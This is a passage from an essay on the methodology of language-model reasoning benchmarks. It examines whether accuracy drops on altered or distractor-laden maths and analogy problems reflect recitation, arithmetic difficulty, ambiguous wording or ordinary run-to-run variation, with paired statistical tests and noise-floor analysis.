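| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
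| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance of the drop in half of the eight models. This holds for significance but overstates how much of the drop itself larger numbers explain. Allowing for digit load removes about half of the effect, measured in log-odds, for Phi-3.5-mini and two fifths for Mistral. It removes only about a fifth for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, just enough to make their borderline results non-significant. Phi-2 also loses a fifth of its effect, but its drop was large enough to stay significant. For the other three models, the size of the numbers explains almost none of the drop.

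The new scores also suggest that the original table contains errors. For five base models, Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the altered items as for the version trained further to follow instructions. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it both have 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Someone probably copied a row. In the rerun, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. Using the published table, ICLR Blogposts had found a significant difference for only four models, including these two.

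### Different models, different reasons

The team then changed the eight worked examples in the prompt to see which changes made the drop disappear. One version only reworded them. Another arranged each solution under headings for the known quantities, the goal and the working. In two more, the model wrote a short Python program that a computer ran, so the model didn't do the arithmetic itself. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on the original items, then on the altered ones.

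| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | With headings | Python | Python with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 → 40 | 45 → 37 | 63 → 46 | 63 → 67 | 66 → 64 |
| Gemma-2b | 19 → 12 | 21 → 11 | 12 → 15 | 14 → 13 | 16 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61 | 67 → 61 | 72 → 71 | 68 → 66 | 68 → 68 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75 | 73 → 69 | 78 → 78 | 75 → 79 | 78 → 80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47 | 21 → 17 | 16 → 13 | 48 → 55 | 49 → 50 |

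Phi-2 is the clearest case of the altered problems being harder because of their arithmetic. When a computer did the calculations, Phi-2's score on the altered items rose from 40% to 67%, while its score on the originals barely changed. It could evidently set up most of the altered problems but got the calculations wrong on some of them.

Długosz and colleagues think that Gemma-2b has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its accuracy no longer dropped on the altered items when the headings made it write this down. The scores provide little support for this explanation. The headings raised its accuracy on the altered items by about 2 points but lowered it on the originals by 7, so the gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the originals.

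For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the drop was significant only with the standard prompt, and the size of the numbers didn't explain it. The team sees no explanation except that these two models replicate patterns from their training data. That makes them the most likely of the eight to be reciting, though the team admits that the models may just be very sensitive to formatting.

Llama-3-8B lost more than half of its accuracy on both sets when the worked examples were reworded, and it often gave no answer. The team compares this to a person doing two tasks at once, since the model has to solve a problem and follow an unfamiliar format. Whatever the cause, comparing original and altered items is uninformative when a model fails most of both.

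All 20 models were in the 2024 study and have open weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced them. The newer models that Singh and colleagues tested lost only 2.4 points on the same kind of altered item. Digit load is also a crude measure. It leaves out fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it counts 100 as heavier than 97, although 100 is easier to calculate with.

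### Is arithmetic part of reasoning?

Both critiques depend on how they define reasoning. The ICLR Blogposts critics divide solving a word problem into two steps, turning the text into a series of operations and carrying them out. They count only the first as reasoning and call the second mechanical. Długosz and colleagues likewise hold that arithmetic failures shouldn't count as reasoning errors. On this view, Phi-2's drop is almost no evidence about its reasoning.

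Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and link it to the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs. Long addition fits that description well, since someone who understands the method for two-digit numbers can also add four-digit ones. A model that can add the shorter numbers but not the longer ones may have learned many sums without learning the method. But Mirzadeh and colleagues also say they chose their numbers to test logical reasoning rather than arithmetic, so by their own standard, arithmetic errors are noise in the experiment.

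The better definition depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do accounts should count every wrong answer. But the experiment was meant to show that the model was reciting solutions, and a drop in accuracy that disappears when the model gets a calculator is poor evidence of that. Calculation errors and reasoning errors also can't be fully separated. Długosz and colleagues cite a study in which larger numbers made models worse at setting up problems, even when a program did the calculating.

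### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A similar dispute began with letter puzzles. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

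Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that puzzles like these are on the web, so GPT-3 might have seen them. They made up an alphabet that starts *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a* and put it at the top of each prompt. They also changed the size of the step from one letter to two. For example, *x y l k* changes to *x y l b*, because *b* comes two places after *k*, so *t n j r* should change to *t n j a*. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, which ask the solver to delete a repeated letter or put letters in order, so the answer uses only letters already in the puzzle.

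Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles also require counting, which language models are known to do badly. To find the letter two places after *r* in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to count to work out positions in a list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up each letter's position, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people (P = 0.496). Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

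One group of failures supports their explanation. When the puzzle was to extend a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine it assumed the step was one and didn't use code to measure it. In the tenth it used code and got the answer right. The team also tried a second invented alphabet, in case the first had entered GPT-4's training data, and the results were nearly the same.

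But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer. With code, it could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing out the reasoning, and testing a version that could do this but not run code would have shown how much. The sample was also small. GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong, including all 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. In 16 of those 20, though, it applied a different rule that also fits the example.

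Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the counting argument. They say a solver needs to know only which letter comes next in the invented alphabet, not that *b* is its sixth letter, and that understanding "next" in a new alphabet is what the puzzle is meant to test. In their experiment, they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the ordinary alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, with only steps of one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%, averaged over all the alphabets. People's scores stayed fairly constant as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' scores fell.

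Each side is right about a different puzzle. With a step of two, a solver has to measure a distance in an unfamiliar list, and Webb and colleagues have evidence that GPT-4 often failed at that. With a step of one, the solver only has to read the neighbouring letter off the page, so counting is a less likely explanation for failure. Finding the neighbour may still be the difficult part for a model, which a separate test can check.

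### Checking that the model understands the new rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared models on 11 ordinary tasks and on versions with changed rules, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped, or a programming language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 did consistently worse under the changed rules. The team wanted to know whether the models had understood the new rules at all before blaming this on memorised procedures, so they proposed a test they call a counterfactual comprehension check.

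One of the tasks is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10. In ordinary arithmetic 35 + 48 is 83, and in base 9 it is 84. The check uses the same description of base 9 but asks only which number comes after a given one. It has to meet two conditions:

- It must be much easier than the main task, so that a failure points to the instructions and not to the difficulty of adding.
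- Its answer must differ between the old and the new rules. Asking what follows 3 is useless, since the answer is 4 in both systems. Asking what follows 8 separates a model that is using base 9 from one that has ignored the instruction.

A model that fails the check may have misunderstood the new rules, so its low score on the main task doesn't show that it can't apply the method under them. If it passes, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation for a low score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged by intuition which questions were simpler.

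Lewis and Mitchell used this check on the shuffled alphabets, asking models for the letter after or before a given one and reporting results separately for letters that had moved. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, even when the letters had moved. Its failures on puzzles with a step of one are therefore hard to attribute to trouble finding the neighbouring letter. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 100% of the time for letters in their usual places but only 82% of the time for moved ones, so some of its puzzle errors could come from this step. At that rate, though, it would still solve a puzzle that needed three such look-ups about 55% of the time.

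Hodel and West's own check was much weaker. They gave GPT-3 the invented alphabet with the easier step of one, and considered the check passed because accuracy stayed at 30% or more of its original level on all but one type of puzzle. A model that loses up to 70% of its accuracy may well not have understood the instructions.

An altered task may be harder than the original even if the model passes a check. Lewis and Mitchell also tested number grids in which the solver fills in a blank. The blank is always at the bottom right in the published version, but they moved it to a random position. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, but its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Counting probably isn't the cause. A blank in the middle may be harder for a program that learned to continue text from left to right, because the clues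 after the blank now matter as much as those before it.

The same method would work for the puzzles of Malek and colleagues. After giving a model the trivialised chameleon problem, a researcher could check whether it has registered the change by asking how many purple chameleons there are, since the answer is 15 in the trivialised item and 13 in the original. For the football version, the question could be which club a Spurs fan and an Arsenal fan support after they meet. A model that can't answer Chelsea hasn't understood the new setting, and its failure on the full problem would wrongly shrink the wording gap. The numbers also need matching. The digit load is 3.6 for the trivialised chameleon problem and 4.7 for the football one, so the rewrite has slightly harder numbers, and easier arithmetic can't be the reason that models do better on it.

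## Could the "wrong" answer be a reasonable reading of the altered problem?

Even with easy numbers and clear rules, an altered item can be unfair if its wording allows a second answer that the writer didn't intend. If a model gives that answer, the researcher marks it wrong and mistakes a difference of interpretation for a failure to reason. The risk is high when the researcher adds an irrelevant detail, because readers expect details to matter.

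### Why readers use what they are told

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative. Speakers try to be truthful, clear, informative and relevant, and listeners assume they are trying. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a petrol station round the corner, the driver concludes it is open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. A solver who makes the same assumption about a mathematics problem will look for a use for every fact in it.

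Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, tested this assumption on 44 German students. The students read about Hans K., whose hobbies include sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the chance that he was one of the 30 engineers in a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. An earlier experiment had found that people rely on such descriptions and neglect the 30%, which psychologists usually count as an error. When students believed that a psychologist had written the description, their average estimate was 76%. When they believed that a computer had picked the sentences at random from the psychologists' files, it was 40%. The text was the same both times, but only a human writer gave them a reason to think that it mattered. (The pattern reversed when the team presented the task as a statistics problem, perhaps because random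 samples have a good reputation in statistics. Each group had only 11 students.)

School word problems encourage a cruder habit of turning the numbers and keywords straight into an equation without picturing the situation. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes pupils who do this, and a model trained on thousands of such problems could learn to do the same. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether someone who used an irrelevant number thought about why it was there.

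### One added remark

Besides changing names and numbers in school problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp, a set in which each problem also contains a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. GPT-4o scored 94.9% without the remarks and 63.1% with them. The reasoning model o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. They concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

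The paper prints three of the problems with models' answers, and they differ in how easy the second answer is to defend.

| Added remark | Intended answer | Models' answer | Can one defend the second answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the kiwis that Oliver picked were smaller than average. How many kiwis does Oliver have? | 190 | 185 | Barely. A small kiwi is still a kiwi. |
| Prices were 10% lower last year. How much should Liam pay now? | $291 | $261.90 | No. The problem gives current prices. |
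| How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, if we plan to donate some of each? | $60 | $39 | Yes. The "if" makes the donation a condition of the question. |

In the last problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and plans to give away 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The models compared the cost of what would be left after the donation. A reader could easily do the same, assuming the problem mentions the donation because it matters to the answer.

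Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule out a simple misunderstanding by changing the eight worked examples in the prompt. In one test, they used eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark, and the scores of the models they highlight stayed about the same. The relevance argument can explain this. In a second experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, students relied more on whatever changed from one question to the next. A model that has seen eight versions without a remark may likewise take the new remark to be the point of the ninth.

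In another test, the eight examples in the prompt came from other GSM-NoOp problems, and their solutions ignored the added remarks. A solver who followed these examples would have learned to do the same, but Llama-3-8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. A reasonable reading of the altered problem is therefore unlikely to explain all of the errors, at least for these small models.

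The team published the main set but not GSM-NoOp, and the paper doesn't explain how they wrote or checked the remarks, so readers can't tell whether most of the remarks resemble the one about prices or the one about bread.

### A re-run that checked the remarks

In March 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment with new remarks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the paper's three examples, told it to avoid ambiguity, and had it add one remark to each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified the remarks as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and labeled only 117 of the 945 truly irrelevant.

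One remark that passed was "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off", in a problem about a later total. One that failed was that officials had reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That takes three points off Qasim's total, so a model that adjusts the total is right and the official answer is wrong.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On all 945 problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. On the 117 audited problems, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Improvements in the models can't explain the recovery on the audited problems, because GPT-4o recovered too, in the version that was current when the original paper appeared.

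Auditing only 117 problems is a minor concern. With a score near 95%, chance can move the result by about 4 points either way, which could hide a real drop of 3 points but not one of 32.

Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the remarks and accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is poor, but two judges who accept such different shares can't score much above 0.40. If kappa was computed on accept-or-reject decisions, Opus also accepted nearly nine in ten of the remarks that GPT-5.5 accepted. The two models differed mainly in strictness, and the drop disappeared with either model as judge.

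A more serious problem is that models judged whether the remarks were ambiguous. Suppose a model wrongly believes that last year's prices affect this year's bill. It will get the problem wrong and also label the remark ambiguous. Filtering on its labels then removes problems that models fail, whether or not a person would find them ambiguous, which is the same selection effect again. Two of the rejected remarks give some reason for concern. One mentioned that the items had been on sale for €12 last month, and the other that the bags used to hold 8 kg last season. Many people would consider both as irrelevant as the days Luis took off in February, so the filter may have kept the easiest distractions as well as the fairest ones.

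The re-run therefore shows that the large drop comes from remarks that models label as possibly relevant. To show that the models' readings were reasonable, the researchers would have needed people to judge the remarks.

### Details that cannot matter

Other experiments use additions whose irrelevance is easier to establish. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one sentence to each of 100 school problems and checked by hand that it left the answer unchanged. In a problem about buying fairground tickets, the new sentence gives the distance a neighbour rides to the bus station. The team varied the sentence's topic, names and numbers, and published the resulting 58,052 problems.

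The OpenAI models of the time solved every variant of at most 18% of the problems they could solve without the extra sentence. This measure is strict, because a single failure counts against the whole problem. At least one prompting method had also already solved each of the 100 problems, which raises the starting scores. Even so, nobody could reasonably read the problem as asking them to use the neighbour's journey to work out the price of a ride.

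In a direct test of the relevance argument, the same experiment found that telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" consistently raised accuracy. The instruction removes the usual assumption that every detail matters, so that assumption probably caused some of the errors, though the instruction may also have warned the model of a trap. Irrelevant sentences that shared names with the problem lowered accuracy more than those that didn't, while the size of the numbers made little difference. A person trying to guess the writer's purpose would also take more notice of a sentence about Jeanne's father than one about a stranger.

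*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated problems from graphs of the reasoning steps to control exactly which distractions went in. Models still chose wrong steps and made more arithmetic errors. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models four-step deductions with extra rules that the deduction didn't need. Most models were stable with up to 32 extra rules, and several were still perfect with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. In a formal puzzle, a model can check whether a rule is needed by following the deduction, without guessing why someone wrote it. Distraction is real, but it varies widely between models and is often small when the addition clearly has no role.

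### Red herrings in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found a large drop on much harder problems. The test has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem adds a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed for the solution. The typical passage has 37 words, compared with 226 for the problem. Akimitsu gave both versions with and without a request for an explanation, and 38 models answered each of the four resulting prompts five times.

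Across 45,402 scored answers, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 18). Without it, the models averaged 58.7%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose score hardly changed.

Thinking didn't clearly help. Models that think by default lost 11.4 points, those that can think but don't by default lost 12.8, and those without a thinking mode lost 13.9. These differences are small enough to be chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points on both versions, so it barely changed the loss.

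In a separate test, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier on average. The difference is small, and chance would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time. Akimitsu takes the direction of the difference as a sign that the models don't notice they have been misled.

A model that treated the passage as part of the problem would behave the same way. The extra information might make the problem look easier, and the model would reason carefully towards a different answer. The explanations fit this account as well as they fit Akimitsu's. When the red herring was added, the share of explanations that matched the worked solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer still followed from the model's own reasoning in about 85% of cases.

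The marking can't settle the matter either. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 97.6% of the answers that both marked. Both were given the official answer, so their agreement shows that they compared answers with it consistently, but not that it was the only defensible one. Akimitsu states that the passages leave the answer unchanged but describes no independent check. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so they stay out of training data, but researchers can request them, so an outside audit is possible.

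Some evidence favours Akimitsu's interpretation. Qwen3.7 Max had the highest accuracy and was among the models that lost the least accuracy, so a capable solver could usually find the intended reading. The result also doesn't contradict the re-run on school problems. GPT-4o solves nearly all of those when no remark is added, so it has capacity to spare for checking whether a remark matters. On problems that models often fail anyway, a misleading passage may do more damage even when it is clearly irrelevant.

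It would help to know which wrong answers the models gave. If most models gave the same one, people could judge whether the passage justified it. Scattered wrong answers would suggest confusion more than a different reading of the passage.

### When a puzzle looks like a misquotation

The relevance argument also applies to trivialised items, which usually contain no added remark. People rarely ask a question whose answer they have just given. The trivialised Linda problem does exactly that, so a reader who knows the original may suspect a copying error and answer the famous question instead. (Some psychologists explain people's wrong answers to the original Linda problem by a similar search for what the questioner meant.)

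A model that takes the altered problem for a misprint and answers the original could create a wording gap without any recitation. The context-shifted item has no famous original, so the model has no reason to suspect a misprint there. But a helpful solver who suspected one would normally mention it, and neither o1's answer about a duck nicknamed "Chicken" nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer of five river crossings did so. Asking the model to answer exactly what is written, in both versions, would show how much of the gap depends on this suspicion.

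### How to audit an item

An audit should start with people who don't know the official answer or the purpose of the experiment. Several of them solve each altered item independently and explain how they read it. A second reading may occur to only some of them, so the number of solvers matters. If one careful reader in four would adopt it, the chance that at least one solver does is 76% with five solvers and 94% with ten.

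A second group then votes on which answers a sensible reader could defend, and more than one can pass. The voters see every different answer the solvers gave, along with the tested models' common wrong answers, each with its reasoning but not its source. Including the models' answers lets voters consider readings that no solver thought of, and hiding the source keeps them from marking an answer down because a machine produced it.

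The team then scores the models twice, once against the official answer and once accepting every defensible answer. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 original items right. On the altered versions it gives the official answer to 63, another defensible answer to 25 and an indefensible one to 12. The strict score drops by 32 points and the lenient score by 7, so 25 of the 32 points come from the wording of the test. The original items need the same lenient marking, or the comparison will favour the altered ones. If the voters reject the official answer, as they surely would for Qasim's baskets, the team has to correct it.

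A context-shifted control requires auditing both the trivialised item and its rewrite for ambiguity, because ambiguity in only one of them can create or hide a gap between the two. Only the solvers and voters should decide which items stay.

Some teams already do part of this. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractions to Bangla school mathematics problems, checked the altered problems in two stages, and kept only those that passed both, 738 from one benchmark and 2,947 from another.

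Publishing the items, with the votes and the rejected drafts, lets others repeat the audit, which outsiders cannot do for GSM-NoOp. But published items may end up in future training data, which is why Akimitsu withheld the economics problems. A team can compromise by publishing a random sample and keeping the rest private. The sample has to be random because hand-picked examples may be clearer or more ambiguous than the full set.

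## Is the gap larger than ordinary variation?

Even fair, well-matched puzzles can produce a wording gap by chance, especially with only 64 reworded puzzles. To judge whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain, we need to know how each model did on each puzzle.

### A test for paired items

Some problems are hard in both wordings, so the two sets of scores are not independent samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) note in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the analysis has to allow for this dependence.

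McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, where the model solves one version and fails the other, because the remaining pairs give no evidence about which wording is easier. If wording makes no difference, the model is equally likely to solve either version in a discordant pair, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the actual result, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

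Let *g* be the number of items gained (failed in the trivialised wording, solved in the rewrite) and *l* the number lost (the reverse). With *n* = *g* + *l*, and *s* the smaller of *g* and *l*, the exact version of the test is

p = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *s*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If *g* and *l* are equal, p is 1.

o3 rose from 75% to 80%, or from 48 items to 51. In the best case it gained three and lost none, so p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. If it gained six and lost three, p is 0.51. No combination that fits o3's scores is significant.

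GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, or from 21 items to 33. Each row below fits those percentages.

| Items gained | Items lost | p |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 26 | 14 | 0.08 |
| 33 | 21 | 0.13 |

A standard test for two separate groups of 64 gives p ≈ 0.03 for all four rows, because it uses only the totals. The published percentages therefore aren't enough to determine whether the gap is significant, but they do set limits, which the next table shows for all nine models.

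| Model | Net gain in items | p with no losses | Most losses that keep p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 0.0005 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 0.001 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8 | 0.008 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6 | 0.03 | 0 |
| o1 | 6 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 0.06 | Never below 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0.13 | Never below 0.05 |
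| o3 | 3 | 0.25 | Never below 0.05 |

A low p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation, but Malek and colleagues' filtering of items could still have produced the gap.

The exact test is also overcautious. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often it raises a false alarm at the 5% level in 9,595 situations with no real difference. The average was 2%, well below the 5% allowed. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split that occurred. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those situations. For GPT-4o, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.02 with 20 gained and 8 lost, and 0.06 with 26 gained and 14 lost. In o3's best case, the p-value falls only to 0.125.

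A real gap can easily fail to reach significance with so few items. Averaged over a range of settings, the exact test needed 67 pairs for a 50% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and 113 pairs for an 80% chance. So o3's result doesn't show that its wording gap is zero.

### How much does a model vary on its own?

The simplest way to measure ordinary variation is to give a model the same items again. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) did this with Opus 5, an Anthropic model, on 18 flawed items it should have rejected. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

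Overall scores vary less than individual answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) ran 76 combinations of model and computing budget five times each on the same 339 questions. The standard deviation of the score across the five runs was typically 1.4 points. On 64 items, the same inconsistency would give a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for each score and 4.6 for the difference between two scores, which is nearly the size of o3's wording gap.

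The noise floor also depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that make decisions about fictional patients, such as whether to move someone to intensive care. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything. The main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The main model's rate was lowest for the intensive care decision (2.2%) and highest for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs (17.9%). The prompt gave no criteria for the drug decision, which suggests that an ambiguous item can make a model look noisy.

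Most of the variation comes from a minority of items. In the same experiment, the main model made the same choice all ten times in 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), which tested models on questions about documents, found even less variation. Models gave identical answers on all 20 runs for 91.3% of 5,116 model-question pairs, and only 1.9% of the pairs had a success rate between 30% and 70%.

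Researchers can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's noise, but the experiment then tests majority voting, which most people don't use.

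### Comparing a change with a harmless one

A model may also change its answer because of a rewording that shouldn't matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that a targeted edit always includes incidental wording changes, so researchers should compare the edit's effect with that of a harmless paraphrase.

Researchers took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex was irrelevant to the diagnosis and swapped every word that indicated it. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. They also had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence per question, changing about the same share of the words. The model then changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% after the sex swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

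The paraphrases used to measure ordinary variation should change about as much text as the edit being tested. When paraphrases changed 5% of the text, a small Llama model changed its answer to one kind of question 6% of the time. When they changed 60%, it did so 14% of the time. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look harmful even if its effect were no larger than ordinary variation.

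Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' sex and writing style. Using 100 medical cases, they ran one test for each combination of four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions, two models and five measures of change, for 120 tests in all. Only five were significant, all for the smaller model and the edit that added expressive words such as "really". Changing the patient's sex never had a significant effect.

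When the baseline was the variation from re-running the unchanged text, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. The method can still find strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's sex changed the small model's answer 87% of the time.

With only 100 cases, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, and some measures are much worse than others at finding one. The flip rate, the share of answers that change, misses any shift that doesn't change the final answer. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, it will still usually answer "yes". Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities directly, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

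KL = sum over the possible answers of *P* × log(*P* / *Q*),

where *P* and *Q* are an answer's probabilities before and after the edit. KL is 0 if nothing changes and about 0.05 in the example. In simulations, KL and a related measure detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate hardly did better than chance.

These measures need access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and they don't suit open-ended answers. For puzzles, a researcher can run each version many times and compare the success rates.

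A context-shifted control has the same problem, since it changes nearly every word. To test whether a gain comes from dropping the famous wording, a team could also paraphrase the trivialised chameleon problem as heavily as possible while keeping the chameleons. If the paraphrase helps as much as the football version, the gain doesn't depend on the new setting.

### Why a flip rate can hide a real shift

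Bellibatlu and colleagues show exactly how little a flip rate reveals. Suppose a model solves an item with probability *p* in one wording and *q* in another. Two attempts at the first wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is its noise floor. One attempt at each wording gives different results with probability

average of the two noise floors + (*q* − *p*)².

A shift of 0.1 in the probability of solving an item adds only 0.01 to the flip rate. If the model solves 1,000 items 50% of the time in the old wording and 60% in the new one, we expect 500 items to flip between solved and unsolved, 490 of them from noise alone. The extra ten are easy to miss, although the model solves 100 more items in the new wording. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore no evidence that the wording is harmless.

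Measuring the noise floor in only one wording can make the comparison misleading. If the success rate rises from 60% in the old wording to 90% in the new one, the expected flip rate between them is 42%. The noise floor in the old wording is 48%, so the model appears to change its answers less than it would by chance.

The wording gap avoids this problem because it records direction, so it shows the full 10 or 30 points. McNemar's test also uses direction, and it works even with a single attempt at each version because random changes are equally likely to be gains or losses.

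### When the average stays the same

Measuring the direction of change has a weakness too, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked eight models each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, with thinking off or at its lowest setting. Their "instability" is the average size of the change in a question's success rate, up or down. They also report the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. All figures below are in points.

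| Model | Benchmark | Change in average score | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | SimpleQA | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Noise inflates the last two columns. If a model solves a question half the time under both conditions, its scores from 20 attempts at each will still differ by about 13 points on average, and selecting the worst tenth of questions selects for bad luck. The team therefore simulated an experiment with no real effect, drawing both sets of answers from those given without the nonsense. The figures in the table have the simulated result subtracted.

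*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calculates from the same data that the median average score changed by 0.7 points, while the median instability was 6.8. The 6.8 appears to be uncorrected, because the median of the 32 corrected values is about 4. Even after correction, real changes were several times larger than the averages suggest.

The nonsense affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. This suggests a check for context-shifted controls. If a famous wording causes the failures, several models should recover on the same puzzles, whereas this kind of instability would spread the recoveries across different puzzles. Thinking made models steadier. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

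### Scoring only the items a model solved before

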